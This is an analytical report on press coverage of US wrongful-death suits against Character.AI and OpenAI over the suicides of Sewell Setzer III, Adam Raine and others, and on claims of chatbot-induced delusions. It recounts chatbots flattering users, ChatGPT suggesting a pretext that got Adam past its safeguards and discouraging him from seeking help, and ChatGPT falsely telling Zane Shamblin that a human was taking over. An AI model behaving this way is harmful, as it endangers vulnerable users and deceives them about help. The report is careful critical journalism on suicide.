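# News coverage of the Tech Justice Law Project's chatbot lawsuits and the debate over AI companions

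## Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI: the first story, October 2024

The Tech Justice Law Project, called Tech Justice Law in 2026, is a US litigation and advocacy group led by the lawyer Meetali Jain. It helped bring the first American wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies. Most people know those cases only through press coverage, which has contributed to a wider public debate over whether people, especially children, should treat chatbots as friends.

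Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had been talking to chatbot characters on the app Character.AI for ten months and had fallen in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024, ten months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

### The app, the groups and the complaint

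A companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, often through a named character. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT handle any task, though some people also use them for company. Beth Greenfield (2024), in the Fortune article *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old's suicide, mom's lawsuit alleges*, explained the difference using a parents' guide from the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Companions simulate emotional bonds, remember personal details, play mentors and friends, and agree with the user more readily than other chatbots do. This tendency to agree and flatter, even when the user is wrong or unwell, is usually called sycophancy.

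Character.AI grew out of a project that Google would not release. Jesse Barron's New York Times Magazine article *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) traces how two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a humanlike chatbot at the company, where a safety review raised concerns about sex, drugs and suicide. They left in 2021 and put Character.AI online the following year. Anyone could write a new character or talk to one that a stranger had made, and by March 2023 an investor was boasting that users spent two hours a day on the platform. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's underlying model and hired both founders back. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy, citing legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). It will wind the platform down if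 no buyer continues it. Several states had opened investigations after the Setzer suit, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Garcia, herself a lawyer, looked for a firm to take the case and found the Social Media Victims Law Center in Seattle. Its founder, Matthew Bergman, is a former asbestos lawyer who sues social media companies on the theory that their apps are defective products. Bergman brought in the Tech Justice Law Project as co-counsel. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns to change the tech industry's incentives, advised on technical matters. It also had some part in the publicity, and Fortune's photograph of Garcia and her son is credited to it.

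A complaint opens a lawsuit by stating one side's allegations, none of which a court has tested when the complaint becomes public. It still gives reporters much of what they need for a story. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (Garcia, 2024) names a victim, a grieving parent and a set of rich defendants, tells the story in order from the first download to the last message, and includes screenshots of the chats and a full transcript of one conversation. It also argues over 93 pages that the app's design caused the boy's depression and death, because a product liability suit fails unless the plaintiff can connect the design to the harm. A newspaper that follows a complaint closely will therefore tend to attribute a suicide to a single cause, which suicide-prevention guidance tells reporters to avoid.

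The complaint was filed on Tuesday, 22 October 2024, according to the court's stamp and Law360's docket listing, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Reuters and NBC also gave the day as Tuesday, but The Guardian and *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) gave it as Wednesday. The confusion may have started with the plaintiff's own side, since the Tech Justice Law Project's press release, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, also put the filing on "Wednesday".

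### What Roose reported

Kevin Roose (2024) reported the story in The New York Times on 23 October, in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* His account of Setzer's last year relied on an interview with Garcia, a draft of the complaint, passages from Setzer's journal and his chat logs. All of this came from the plaintiff's side. Garcia had recovered chats by resetting her son's password, and she had found the journal in his bedroom. The logs and journal are good evidence of what Setzer and the chatbot wrote but weaker evidence of why he died, and someone with a stake in the lawsuit had gone through them before Roose did.

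The article opens on Setzer's last day, with the boy and the chatbot telling each other "I miss you". Roose then recounts how Setzer grew attached to "Dany", his grades fell, and he lost interest in Formula 1 and Fortnite, while his parents saw only a teenager absorbed in his phone. Roose prints a conversation in which Setzer confides thoughts of suicide and the chatbot protests. He follows it directly with the final exchange, in which the chatbot asks Setzer to "come home", and then the death. He adds caveats only after that. By the time he writes that adolescent mental health problems "rarely stem from a single cause", the reader already has the chatbot in mind as the cause.

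Still, the story has more caveats than its later reputation suggests. Roose calls claims about the mental health effects of these apps "largely unproven" and warns that Setzer's experience may not be typical of young users. He reports that Setzer was diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child and, from early 2024, had five sessions with a therapist and new diagnoses of anxiety and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder. Roose had tried AI friends for an earlier column and mostly enjoyed it. Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher with no stake in the suit, told him that AI companionship was not "inherently dangerous" but that there was evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users and for people going through change, as teenagers often are.

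Roose also disclosed that he met Garcia during "a news media tour timed with the filing of her lawsuit", at the office of a media start-up where the former CNN journalist Laurie Segall was interviewing her for a YouTube show. He wrote that "a bit of a doom-industrial complex" was forming around AI and social media, with groups jockeying to hold tech companies accountable for harm to children. He added that some critics saw these efforts as a lawyer-led cash grab or a moral panic. Garcia came across as a fierce and intelligent advocate who was aware that her family's loss was becoming part of a campaign.

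Roose's article contradicts the complaint on whether Setzer understood that Dany was not a real person. Roose writes that he did, and that a notice above every chat reminded him that the characters' words were made up. Garcia's lawyers allege that he lacked the maturity or mental capacity to understand this. Garcia's own recollection supports Roose's account. She told Roose that when she asked her son whom he was talking to, he said it was just an AI bot, and she felt relieved. But in journal entries that Barron printed a year later, Setzer wrote of detaching from reality and said he would "shift to Westeros", the world of the series. He could have known what Dany was in the spring of 2023 and been much less sure by the following February. News reports had little space for that possibility, and Garcia's lawyers had a reason to leave it out of the complaint, since their claim of deceptive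 design was stronger if he had believed the character was real.

### How the story travelled

The plaintiff's side used stronger language than Roose had. In the press release, Garcia called the product a dangerous app that had "abused and preyed on my son", and Jain said "the platform itself is the predator". The release linked to the complaint, offered photographs of mother and son, and gave an address for interview requests. Sky News ran Garcia's statement and Fortune ran Jain's.

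The story spread within days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gathers 38 items on the case, most of them from the first weeks. In Malaysia, The Star reprinted Roose's article as *Can AI be blamed for a teen's suicide?* The most widely repeated line was "come home", which appeared in a New York Post headline and in the opening paragraphs of the Daily Mail, The Washington Post and The Independent. The Telegraph's headline stated as fact that the boy had died so that he and the chatbot could be together in death. One photography website wrongly described Character.AI as Google-owned.

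Garcia also gave her account on television. In a CBS interview summarised by The Jerusalem Post, she said that her son had believed he could enter the chatbot's world. A week after the filing, she told CNN that the designers had released the app without guardrails or testing and had built it to keep children addicted. Roose played part of his interview with her on his podcast, *Hard Fork*.

Greenfield's article for Fortune attributes the central claim to Garcia with some care, but then says in Greenfield's own voice that the boy killed himself "after the bot told him" to come home. It omits Roose's warning about single causes, his remark that the effects are unproven, and the earlier conversation in which the chatbot objected. The framing (the cause a report emphasizes and the remedy it suggests) also differs. Roose asked whether AI could be blamed for a death, while Fortune gave readers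 a list of warning signs to look for in their own children.

Fortune and the later legal coverage in the ABA Journal omitted another caveat, which appeared in the complaint itself. Character.AI let users rewrite a chatbot's replies, and the word "edited" then appeared beneath the message. Garcia's lawyers disclosed that some of Setzer's chats were marked this way and that they could not tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful. They added that the screenshots in the complaint were unedited unless so marked. The point is small, but it matters for any article that treats a line of chat as the chatbot's own words.

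Two days after Roose's article, Ross Douthat argued in his Times column that popular stories about robots had prepared people for machines that think without feeling and might rebel, but not for machines that perform affection fluently with, as far as anyone can tell, no self behind it. He thought this was a problem for almost everyone who uses such chatbots at length, not only for those with "a special vulnerability" like Setzer's. Roose had been more careful about generalising from one boy.

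The magazine article that Barron published in October 2025 is the most thorough account in print. He spent three days with Garcia, read previously unpublished chats, and spoke to former Google employees who asked for anonymity. He also took the company's legal defence seriously. His findings complicated the first reports. As early as September 2023, Setzer had told a different character, a "therapist", that he was thinking of suicide, and that chatbot had urged him to talk to family or friends or to call a hotline. "You really don't understand," he replied. Garcia's explanation for his death had also changed. At first she blamed an addiction to a screen. After months of reading his chats and journal, she came to think that her son had been grieving, and that by taking his phone away five days before his death she had unknowingly cut him off from someone he loved. The Tech Justice Law Project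 reprinted the whole article on its website.

### The disputed lines

In *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*, the online magazine Freethink objected that reporters and lawyers had taken two passages from conversations that read quite differently in full.

In one conversation, the Daenerys character asked Setzer whether he was considering suicide, and he answered with a doubt about going ahead. The main text of the complaint gives the chatbot's reply as "That's not a reason not to go through with it." The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes a slightly longer version, which begins "Don't talk that way" and has "not a good reason", and says the reply appeared to normalise or even encourage his feelings. Freethink quotes what came next, "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!", amid narrated sobbing.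 It interprets the chatbot as dismissing his particular worry as a poor reason to stay alive when there were better ones.

Freethink is right about this passage. The whole reply pleads with Setzer not to die, and the complaint's paragraph leaves out both the opening words and the pleading. Roose's first article had already quoted a similar protest from another chat, in which Dany tells him "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me", so its readers had some warning that the record was mixed. The sentence quoted in the complaint is garbled enough that a distressed 14-year-old might have misread it. That would make it a bad sentence to send a child, but sending it would not be the same as encouraging suicide.

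The "come home" exchange is harder to interpret. Freethink reads it as role-play, in which the chatbot was asking a character to return to a fictional world and had no way to know that the boy meant anything else. One chat in the court record supports this reading. Setzer promises the chatbot that he will "keep living and trying to get back to you", so at least once he connected getting back to her with staying alive. Barron's reporting points the other way. He found that the character tried to dissuade Setzer when he used words like "suicide", but told him to "just … get here" when he wrote that he was trying to reach her and would see her soon. Barron calls this openly persuading him to go through with it. The published chats don't support a claim that strong, since the one Barron prints from late 2023 soon turned back into romance. Even so, his reporting shows that the software reacted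 to explicit words about suicide and missed the euphemism.

According to Barron's anonymous sources, the engineers who built the earlier chatbot at Google knew about this weakness. They could fix its answers to explicit questions, but not its responses to indirect and metaphorical talk, which is how many suicidal people speak. One former employee remembered suicide as a "big, big, big discussion". At least one engineer who had set out the risks in a memo then went to Character.AI with the founders. If that is accurate, the innocent reading of "come home" helps the company less than Freethink suggests. A chatbot that cannot tell fantasy from a suicidal person's goodbye did not encourage anyone in the ordinary sense, but the failure was foreseeable, and the app was open to children.

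Garcia's case rests more on the chatbot's design and missing safeguards than on any single line of dialogue. Her complaint alleges that the defendants "failed to offer help or notify his parents" when Setzer expressed suicidal thoughts, and that the Daenerys character kept returning to the subject after he had raised it. Garcia (2025), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, blamed the design as a whole: humanlike mannerisms, constant validation, long memory, and encouragement to keep talking. Tech Justice Law's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, makes the same argument and says the system activated no meaningful safeguards. That claim is hard to reconcile with the "therapist" chatbot's mention of a hotline. But the advice came from one character among many, inside the fiction, and Setzer could close that chat and go back to Dany, who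 by Roose's account rarely broke character. Freethink concedes that no human learned of the conversation, and that a clever lawyer could argue negligence from the failure to warn anyone.

Freethink argues more broadly that there is barely any good research on chatbots and adolescent mental health, and that parents who sued over songs, games and a television series generally lost. Both points are fair, but they don't show that Character.AI was safe for Setzer. Freethink also does not rule out that chatbots cause real problems for some young people.

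### A ruling and a settlement, but no trial

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), mostly refused. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a valid claim. Conway's order tells the boy's story under its own heading and states as fact that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, but this account is a summary of Garcia's amended complaint, not a finding by the court.

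The company's main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Conway accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to invoke its customers' rights. But the company also had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. She wrote that it relied mostly on analogies with video games and social media and didn't explain why words "strung together" by a language model express anything. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Tech Justice Law says she concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, which goes further than the judge did. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis "cursory".

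Conway held that the app counted as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, and not from ideas and expressions within it. The product claims could therefore make little use of the lines that reporters quoted most, except as evidence of what the design had allowed. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others proceed towards a trial in November 2026.

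On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Clare Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas had settled, that the terms were not available, and that Bergman and Character.AI would not comment. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) quoted the Florida filing's description of a "mediated settlement in principle". Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) referred to companies "whose AI chatbots encouraged teens to hurt or kill themselves", without the word "allegedly".

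The settlement reports include no admission that would support that wording. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No jury heard the evidence, and Character.AI never had to explain under oath why its chatbot asked a 14-year-old to come home.

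## Adam Raine and ChatGPT: how a suicide was reported, August 2025 onward

Setzer had spent ten months on an app built for talking to invented characters, whereas Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a widely used, general-purpose chatbot. Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in southern California, began using it regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry and chemistry. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in San Francisco. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times the same day, in *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025).

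A friend of the family had suggested a lawsuit and put the Raines in touch with Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project. She filed it jointly with Edelson, a Chicago firm that has brought privacy class actions against technology companies for two decades. Hill called it the first known wrongful-death case against OpenAI.

After the Setzer coverage, a worried parent could look for Character.AI on a child's phone. But ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, which by OpenAI's count 700 million people were using every week, and Matthew Raine had thought of it as a study aid. Under the subheading "A Global Psychological Experiment", Hill wrote that people had first treated these chatbots as a better search engine or a party game, but now used them as companions and even therapists, with no settled research on the effects. The studies she cited had mixed results. A survey of 1,006 students who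 used the companion app Replika found mostly positive effects, and some students said they no longer had suicidal thoughts. A randomised study by OpenAI and MIT linked heavier daily use to more loneliness.

TIME and Semafor both discussed the Raine suit alongside Garcia's, according to excerpts on the Tech Justice Law Project's page *TJLP in the News*. Jain told CBS that the Raine suit was, to her knowledge, the country's second wrongful-death case over a chatbot, and that she suspected there were many more.

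### What Hill reported and how she knew it

The Raines declined to share the full transcript with the Times, so the chats Hill quotes are those their lawyers had included in the *Complaint* (2025). She discloses this only near the end, after most of the painful exchanges. Roose, by contrast, had seen some of Setzer's own logs and journal.

Besides using those excerpts, she spoke to Adam's parents, a sister, friends and five outside experts. She also quoted an internal message in which Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff that some of ChatGPT's responses showed where the safeguards "did not work as intended".

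She describes Adam as a prankster who had a rough year. His school's basketball team had dropped him, and he had switched to online schooling because of a bowel condition. He was also going to the gym with his brother almost every night, and his grades were improving. In late November 2024 he began telling ChatGPT that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life, and it replied with sympathetic, hopeful messages. From January it gave him information about suicide methods when he asked, and from March he attempted suicide several times.

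Hill reports that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to tell someone how he felt, and that his father found helpline messages again and again in the log. Adam had learned to bypass the safeguards with a pretext ChatGPT had suggested. At some of the worst moments, the chatbot steered him away from help. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT told him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The complaint gives the helpline messages much less space than Hill does and calls them "perfunctory".

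In an interview before the suit, a member of OpenAI's safety team told Hill that an earlier version of the chatbot gave a hotline number whenever it detected talk of suicide, and otherwise refused to engage. Experts advised the company that continuing the conversation might support people better, and users found the cut-off jarring. OpenAI settled on what the employee described as a middle ground, in which the chatbot offers resources and keeps talking. In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat the same behaviour as a way of prolonging sessions. Hill's account suggests that it was at least partly a judgement about how to care for users, which went badly wrong over months of conversation with a suicidal boy.

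She writes that why Adam took his life is "impossible to know with certainty", and lists his medication, reading and isolation as possible factors alongside the hours he spent with ChatGPT. Jonathan Singer, a suicide-prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told her, "It's rarely one thing." But the article closes with the parents' belief that their son would still be alive without ChatGPT. Matthew Raine's first reaction to the log had been that Adam was "best friends with ChatGPT", while Maria Raine's was "ChatGPT killed my son."

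### "Suicide coach" and the word counts

The complaint blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week to beat a Google launch, and that it gave the model a long memory, humanlike mannerisms and heightened sycophancy to make users dependent. News reports repeated some of these allegations, but two simpler details, a phrase and a pair of numbers, spread more widely.

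The phrase "suicide coach" comes from a heading in the complaint, "From Confidant to Suicide Coach". Courthouse News quoted it in its report on the filing and attributed it to the parents, as did Loreben Tuquero (2025) in a December article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. By then lawyers had reused it in the press release for seven more suits against OpenAI. The word "coach" implies that ChatGPT was working towards an aim. The quoted chats do show ChatGPT answering technical questions that it should have refused, but the phrase doesn't account for the replies that told Adam to talk to someone.

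The numbers come from paragraph 70, which lists 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Jain rounded them for Rolling Stone to "about 200" and "more than 1,200", and said that the system had never shut the conversation down. The ratio does not show who kept bringing the subject up, partly because ChatGPT writes at length. Tuquero found that it answered one short message from Adam with 384 words. The word "suicide" also appears in refusals, expressions of concern and the name of the national helpline, so a chatbot that only referred a boy to that helpline would have a high count too.

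Other figures in the same part of the complaint are more relevant to ChatGPT's design. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December to over 20 by April. They say that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation, and that the software gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm score of zero. That score suggests the software failed to detect the risk at the end, which is a different fault from OpenAI ignoring its warnings.

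Many of the follow-up reports had little to go on besides the complaint. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* credits Hill with the first report and then goes through the complaint. Some of the coverage contained small errors. 404 Media says Adam began confiding in ChatGPT in early 2024, months before the date given in the complaint. Tuquero dates one conversation to five days before Adam's death but then says he died a day after it.

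### OpenAI's two responses, and the case in December 2026

OpenAI came close to conceding a fault in its first statement, emailed to Hill. The company said it was deeply saddened, and that its safeguards worked best in "common, short exchanges" but that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It also published a blog post on the day of the filing about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In September it introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent when ChatGPT detects signs of possible harm. Maria Raine had told Hill that the lack of any such alert devastated her.

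In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. It also said that he had broken the company's terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" in a fuller version of the report carried by Claims Journal (2025). He said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

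Both Hill and the complaint date the start of Adam's decline to the autumn of 2024, so the history of suicidal thoughts, if accurate, would weaken any claim that ChatGPT made a healthy boy suicidal. It is a much weaker defense of the company's record on safety, because its safeguards exist to protect people with such a history. The argument about terms of use is also a poor defense on safety, whatever its merit in court.

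In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published on the day of the filing, OpenAI promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". The company also complained that the suit quoted selectively, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, where reporters could not read them. Its objection has some force. Tuquero counted 384 words in one ChatGPT reply, from portions of the transcript that the family had by then given PolitiFact. The lawsuit's opening pages quote 39 of those words, including "Still listening. Still your friend." The rest might make the reply look better or worse. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is also selective, since it leaves out what ChatGPT wrote between them.

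On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits over ChatGPT and mental health, including Raine, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that one court will handle the pretrial work and the shared question of whether GPT-4o is defective. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By then the Tech Justice Law Project was no longer listed on the Raines' filings, and the cover of their *First Amended Complaint* names only Edelson lawyers. But Jain represents another family in the coordinated cases, the parents of a 15-year-old boy from Lebanon.

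By 1 December 2026 the number of suits had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, and eDiscovery Today (2026) points out that product liability law will not apply if the courts agree. The negligence claims do not depend on that classification. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

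### Seventy-one articles

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examines coverage of this kind. The three researchers, based in Quebec, searched mainly Google News for articles that paired chatbots with words such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "crisis". They screened the first 100 results for each query, which gave them 214 articles, and kept 71 in English or French that described a specific case. Those 71 articles covered 36 cases. Two coders filled in a template for each article and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers did not check the stories against medical or court records, because they were studying the reporting itself.

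The table gives their main counts. Hill's article was not in their sample, and the last column applies their categories to it.

| Category | Articles in the review | Hill's article |
|---|---|---|
| Headline tone | Alarmist in 29 of 71, neutral in 16 | Neutral, or at most a warning |
| Crisis helpline | Present in 18 of 71 | Present, at the end |
| Experts | Quoted in 48 of 71 | Five quoted |
| Alternative explanations | Present in 4 of 71 | Present |
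| Main evidence | Chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61 | Chat logs, as excerpted in the complaint |
| Wording on cause | "Alleged" in 33 of 61, "contributed to" in 14, "caused" in 5 | Blame attributed to the parents |
| Calls for regulation | Present in 51 of 60 | None |

Hill does better than most of the sample on nearly every row, but the row on evidence is harder to judge. The coders had separate categories for chat logs and for lawsuits or complaints, and Hill's quotations belong in both. They recorded lawsuits or complaints as the main evidence in only seven articles. If they usually filed articles like Hill's under chat logs, the figure of 34 for that category overstates how many reporters had seen a log and obscures how often a plaintiff's lawyer chose the quotations.

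The researchers had predicted that many articles would claim more than their evidence could support, but the wording on cause was more cautious than they expected. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, an account for general readers, Alexandre Hudon writes that many articles described AI as having "contributed to" or even "caused" a breakdown. Those two labels account for 19 of the 61 coded articles, a little under a third. But a reporter can easily write "alleged" in every paragraph and still offer readers only one explanation, and 57 of the 71 articles gave no alternative explanation.

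The review counts articles rather than people, so a death that ten outlets covered counts ten times. Its abstract refers to suicide deaths in 35 of 61 "cases", but the 61 are articles, which cover only 36 cases altogether. The finding that 19 of 21 reports about minors involved a death may therefore be based on a handful of children.

The share of articles that mentioned a lawsuit also depends on which total is used. The review reports 93%, which is 42 of the 45 articles with an entry in the lawsuit field. As a share of all 71 articles, it is 59%. If the coders tended to leave the field blank when an article mentioned no lawsuit, the lower figure is more accurate. That is still a majority, and Chung and colleagues link it to the ready-made material that lawsuits give reporters, as Garcia's did.

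The review cannot show how common such harm is, because it has no count of users to compare the cases with. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which Tuquero calculated to be about 1.2 million people. In a group that large, some people will die by suicide whether or not a chatbot makes things worse, and news stories alone are not enough to distinguish those deaths from any that a chatbot contributed to.

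The dates also limit the review. The search allowed articles from November 2022 onwards, but the earliest it kept appeared on 16 September 2025, the day Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee, and the last on 19 January 2026. Google News may have ranked recent stories first. Whatever the reason, the sample misses both of the Times articles that set the pattern, and covers months with many new suits and the Character.AI settlement. The review therefore covers only how the press followed the story after it began.

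### What reporting guidance asks

Suicide-prevention bodies, including the World Health Organization, publish guidance for journalists because prominent, detailed reports of a suicide can lead vulnerable people to imitate it. They ask reporters to leave out the method, keep headlines and placement restrained, and say where readers can find help. They also ask them not to romanticise the death, print a suicide note, or attribute the suicide to a single cause.

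Hill followed the last two pieces of advice but broke the first by naming the method and printing exchanges about it. The complaint gave her a reason to, since those exchanges are the family's strongest evidence that the product was defective. The logs are also a little like a suicide note written over several months, but ChatGPT wrote part of them, and its conduct is the subject of the lawsuit. If reporters withheld all of the logs, the public could not judge the claim against OpenAI. Reporters could still say that ChatGPT answered technical questions about a method and leave out the answers.

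### One cause or several

In February 2026 the technology blog Techdirt took the objection to single causes further in *Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, which argues that anyone who says a chatbot caused a suicide is claiming to know something that experts admit they don't. It draws on a Times article about psychiatrists who lost patients to suicide without warning. One of them, Igor Galynker, lost three in nearly 40 years, and none had told him of any suicidal intent. By one estimate, about half of the people who die by suicide had denied such intent in the preceding week or month. Techdirt argues that blaming the chatbot means assuming the person's despair would have lifted without it, and sees no evidence for that. It adds that the public has already blamed cyberbullying, then social media, then Amazon, and that a lawsuit offers grieving people an enemy while mental health care keeps failing.

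This is a fair answer to "ChatGPT killed my son" as a statement of fact, since nobody knows whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT. But Techdirt also concedes that a chatbot can make things worse for someone already in crisis, which is most of what a more modest version of the Raines' case needs. Hudon, the psychiatrist on the Quebec review, writes that mental health crises usually come from several factors acting together and that AI may be one of them. California courts generally ask whether a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, and it doesn't have to be the only one. A reader commenting on the Techdirt article similarly wrote that we may never know whether an AI caused a suicide, but we can ask whether its maker took reasonable steps to avoid one.

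Techdirt's best evidence also fits this case badly, because Galynker's patients hid their intentions, while Adam told ChatGPT about his intentions and attempts over months. The difficulty of predicting a concealed suicide therefore does little to excuse ChatGPT's replies. The Raines would still have to persuade a jury that different replies would probably have made a difference. That is hard to prove from excerpts when Adam may have had suicidal thoughts for years, but the jury, unlike Hill's readers, could see the whole transcript.

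## The seven OpenAI lawsuits of November 2025 and the phrase "AI psychosis"

Ten weeks after the Raines went to court, OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits in one day. The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had worked together on Garcia's case, filed them in California state courts on Thursday, 6 November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide. In the other three the plaintiffs are alive and blame ChatGPT for delusions. The joint press release that the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) put out that day gives these details:

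| Person | Age | Home | Outcome | County of filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas | Died | Los Angeles |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Georgia | Died | San Francisco |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida | Died | San Francisco |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Oregon | Died | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Wisconsin | Survived | San Francisco |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | North Carolina | Survived | Los Angeles |
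| Allan Brooks | 48 | Ontario, Canada | Survived | Los Angeles |

Only one of these seven people, Lacey, was under 18, and the parental controls that OpenAI had introduced in September would not have helped the other six. The earlier Setzer and Raine cases had made chatbots look mainly like a danger to teenagers.

### One defect, two kinds of harm

The lawyers blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy, as the Raines had, both for suicide and for users' false belief that they had made a great discovery, though these are not obviously the same kind of injury. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says will praise a hopeless theory of physics, and it may also affirm someone's reasons for wanting to die. If the lawyers are right, all seven cases involve the same design fault, and OpenAI can less easily blame any of them on an unusual user.

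The arrangement also suited reporters. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) offered them the complaints and "client stories" on request. Kashmir Hill's headline in The New York Times, which the Tech Justice Law Project lists on its page about the Shamblin suit, covered both the suicides and the delusions: "Lawsuits Blame ChatGPT for Suicides and Harmful Delusions". The Guardian's headline referred only to suicide, with the phrase "suicide coach". Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (Olson, 2025) began with Irwin, although he was 30 and his trouble involved a theory about faster-than-light travel.

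The lawyers sometimes present allegations as fact. Their release says the lawsuits "show" that OpenAI compressed its safety testing, when so far they only allege it. The Tech Justice Law Project's page about the seven cases refers to "delusional disorders induced by" GPT-4o, which assumes both a diagnosis and a cause.

### A death and two survivors in the press

CNN covered Shamblin's death in the most detail. For *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*, Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera read nearly 70 pages of chats from the hours before he died on 25 July 2025, and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. The Tech Justice Law Project dates the article 20 November, but a version probably ran on 6 November or very soon after, because the article refers to a suit filed "on Thursday" and quotes OpenAI on "today's filings". The article places the suit in San Francisco, but the lawyers' list has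 it in Los Angeles.

The CNN reporters could read Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT, whereas Hill had only the excerpts in the complaint when she wrote about Raine. They say in their own voice that ChatGPT "repeatedly encouraged" Shamblin as he talked about ending his life. It first gave him a hotline number after about four and a half hours. Weeks earlier, it had told him that a human was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically. A false promise of human help is a serious fault in a product that suicidal people use, whatever the cause of his death.

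The article also includes material that complicates the lawsuit. In June ChatGPT had given Shamblin the national helpline, deep in a long reply, and on the last night it told him he would not be weak for staying. He had earlier mental health problems, and he admitted in his suicide note that he had never applied for a job, though he had often told his parents about his applications. But CNN opened with the death scene, named the method and printed much of ChatGPT's affectionate farewell, all of which suicide-reporting guidance advises against.

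Shamblin's case is also a rough test of the theory about GPT-4o, because he had used ChatGPT since October 2023, before that model existed. In January 2024 ChatGPT praised his father's support and encouraged him to find a therapist. His family alleges that the relationship changed late that year, after the new model arrived, and by June 2025 it was telling him that he didn't owe his parents "immediacy" in answering their texts. The theory predicts that sequence, but his parents could see by Thanksgiving 2024 that he was struggling. A depressed man talks to a chatbot differently, so his logs alone can't show whether the change came from the software or from him.

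The Shamblins want a court to make OpenAI automatically end any conversation about suicide. The company's chatbot used to do something similar, but OpenAI told Hill that experts had advised it to stop.

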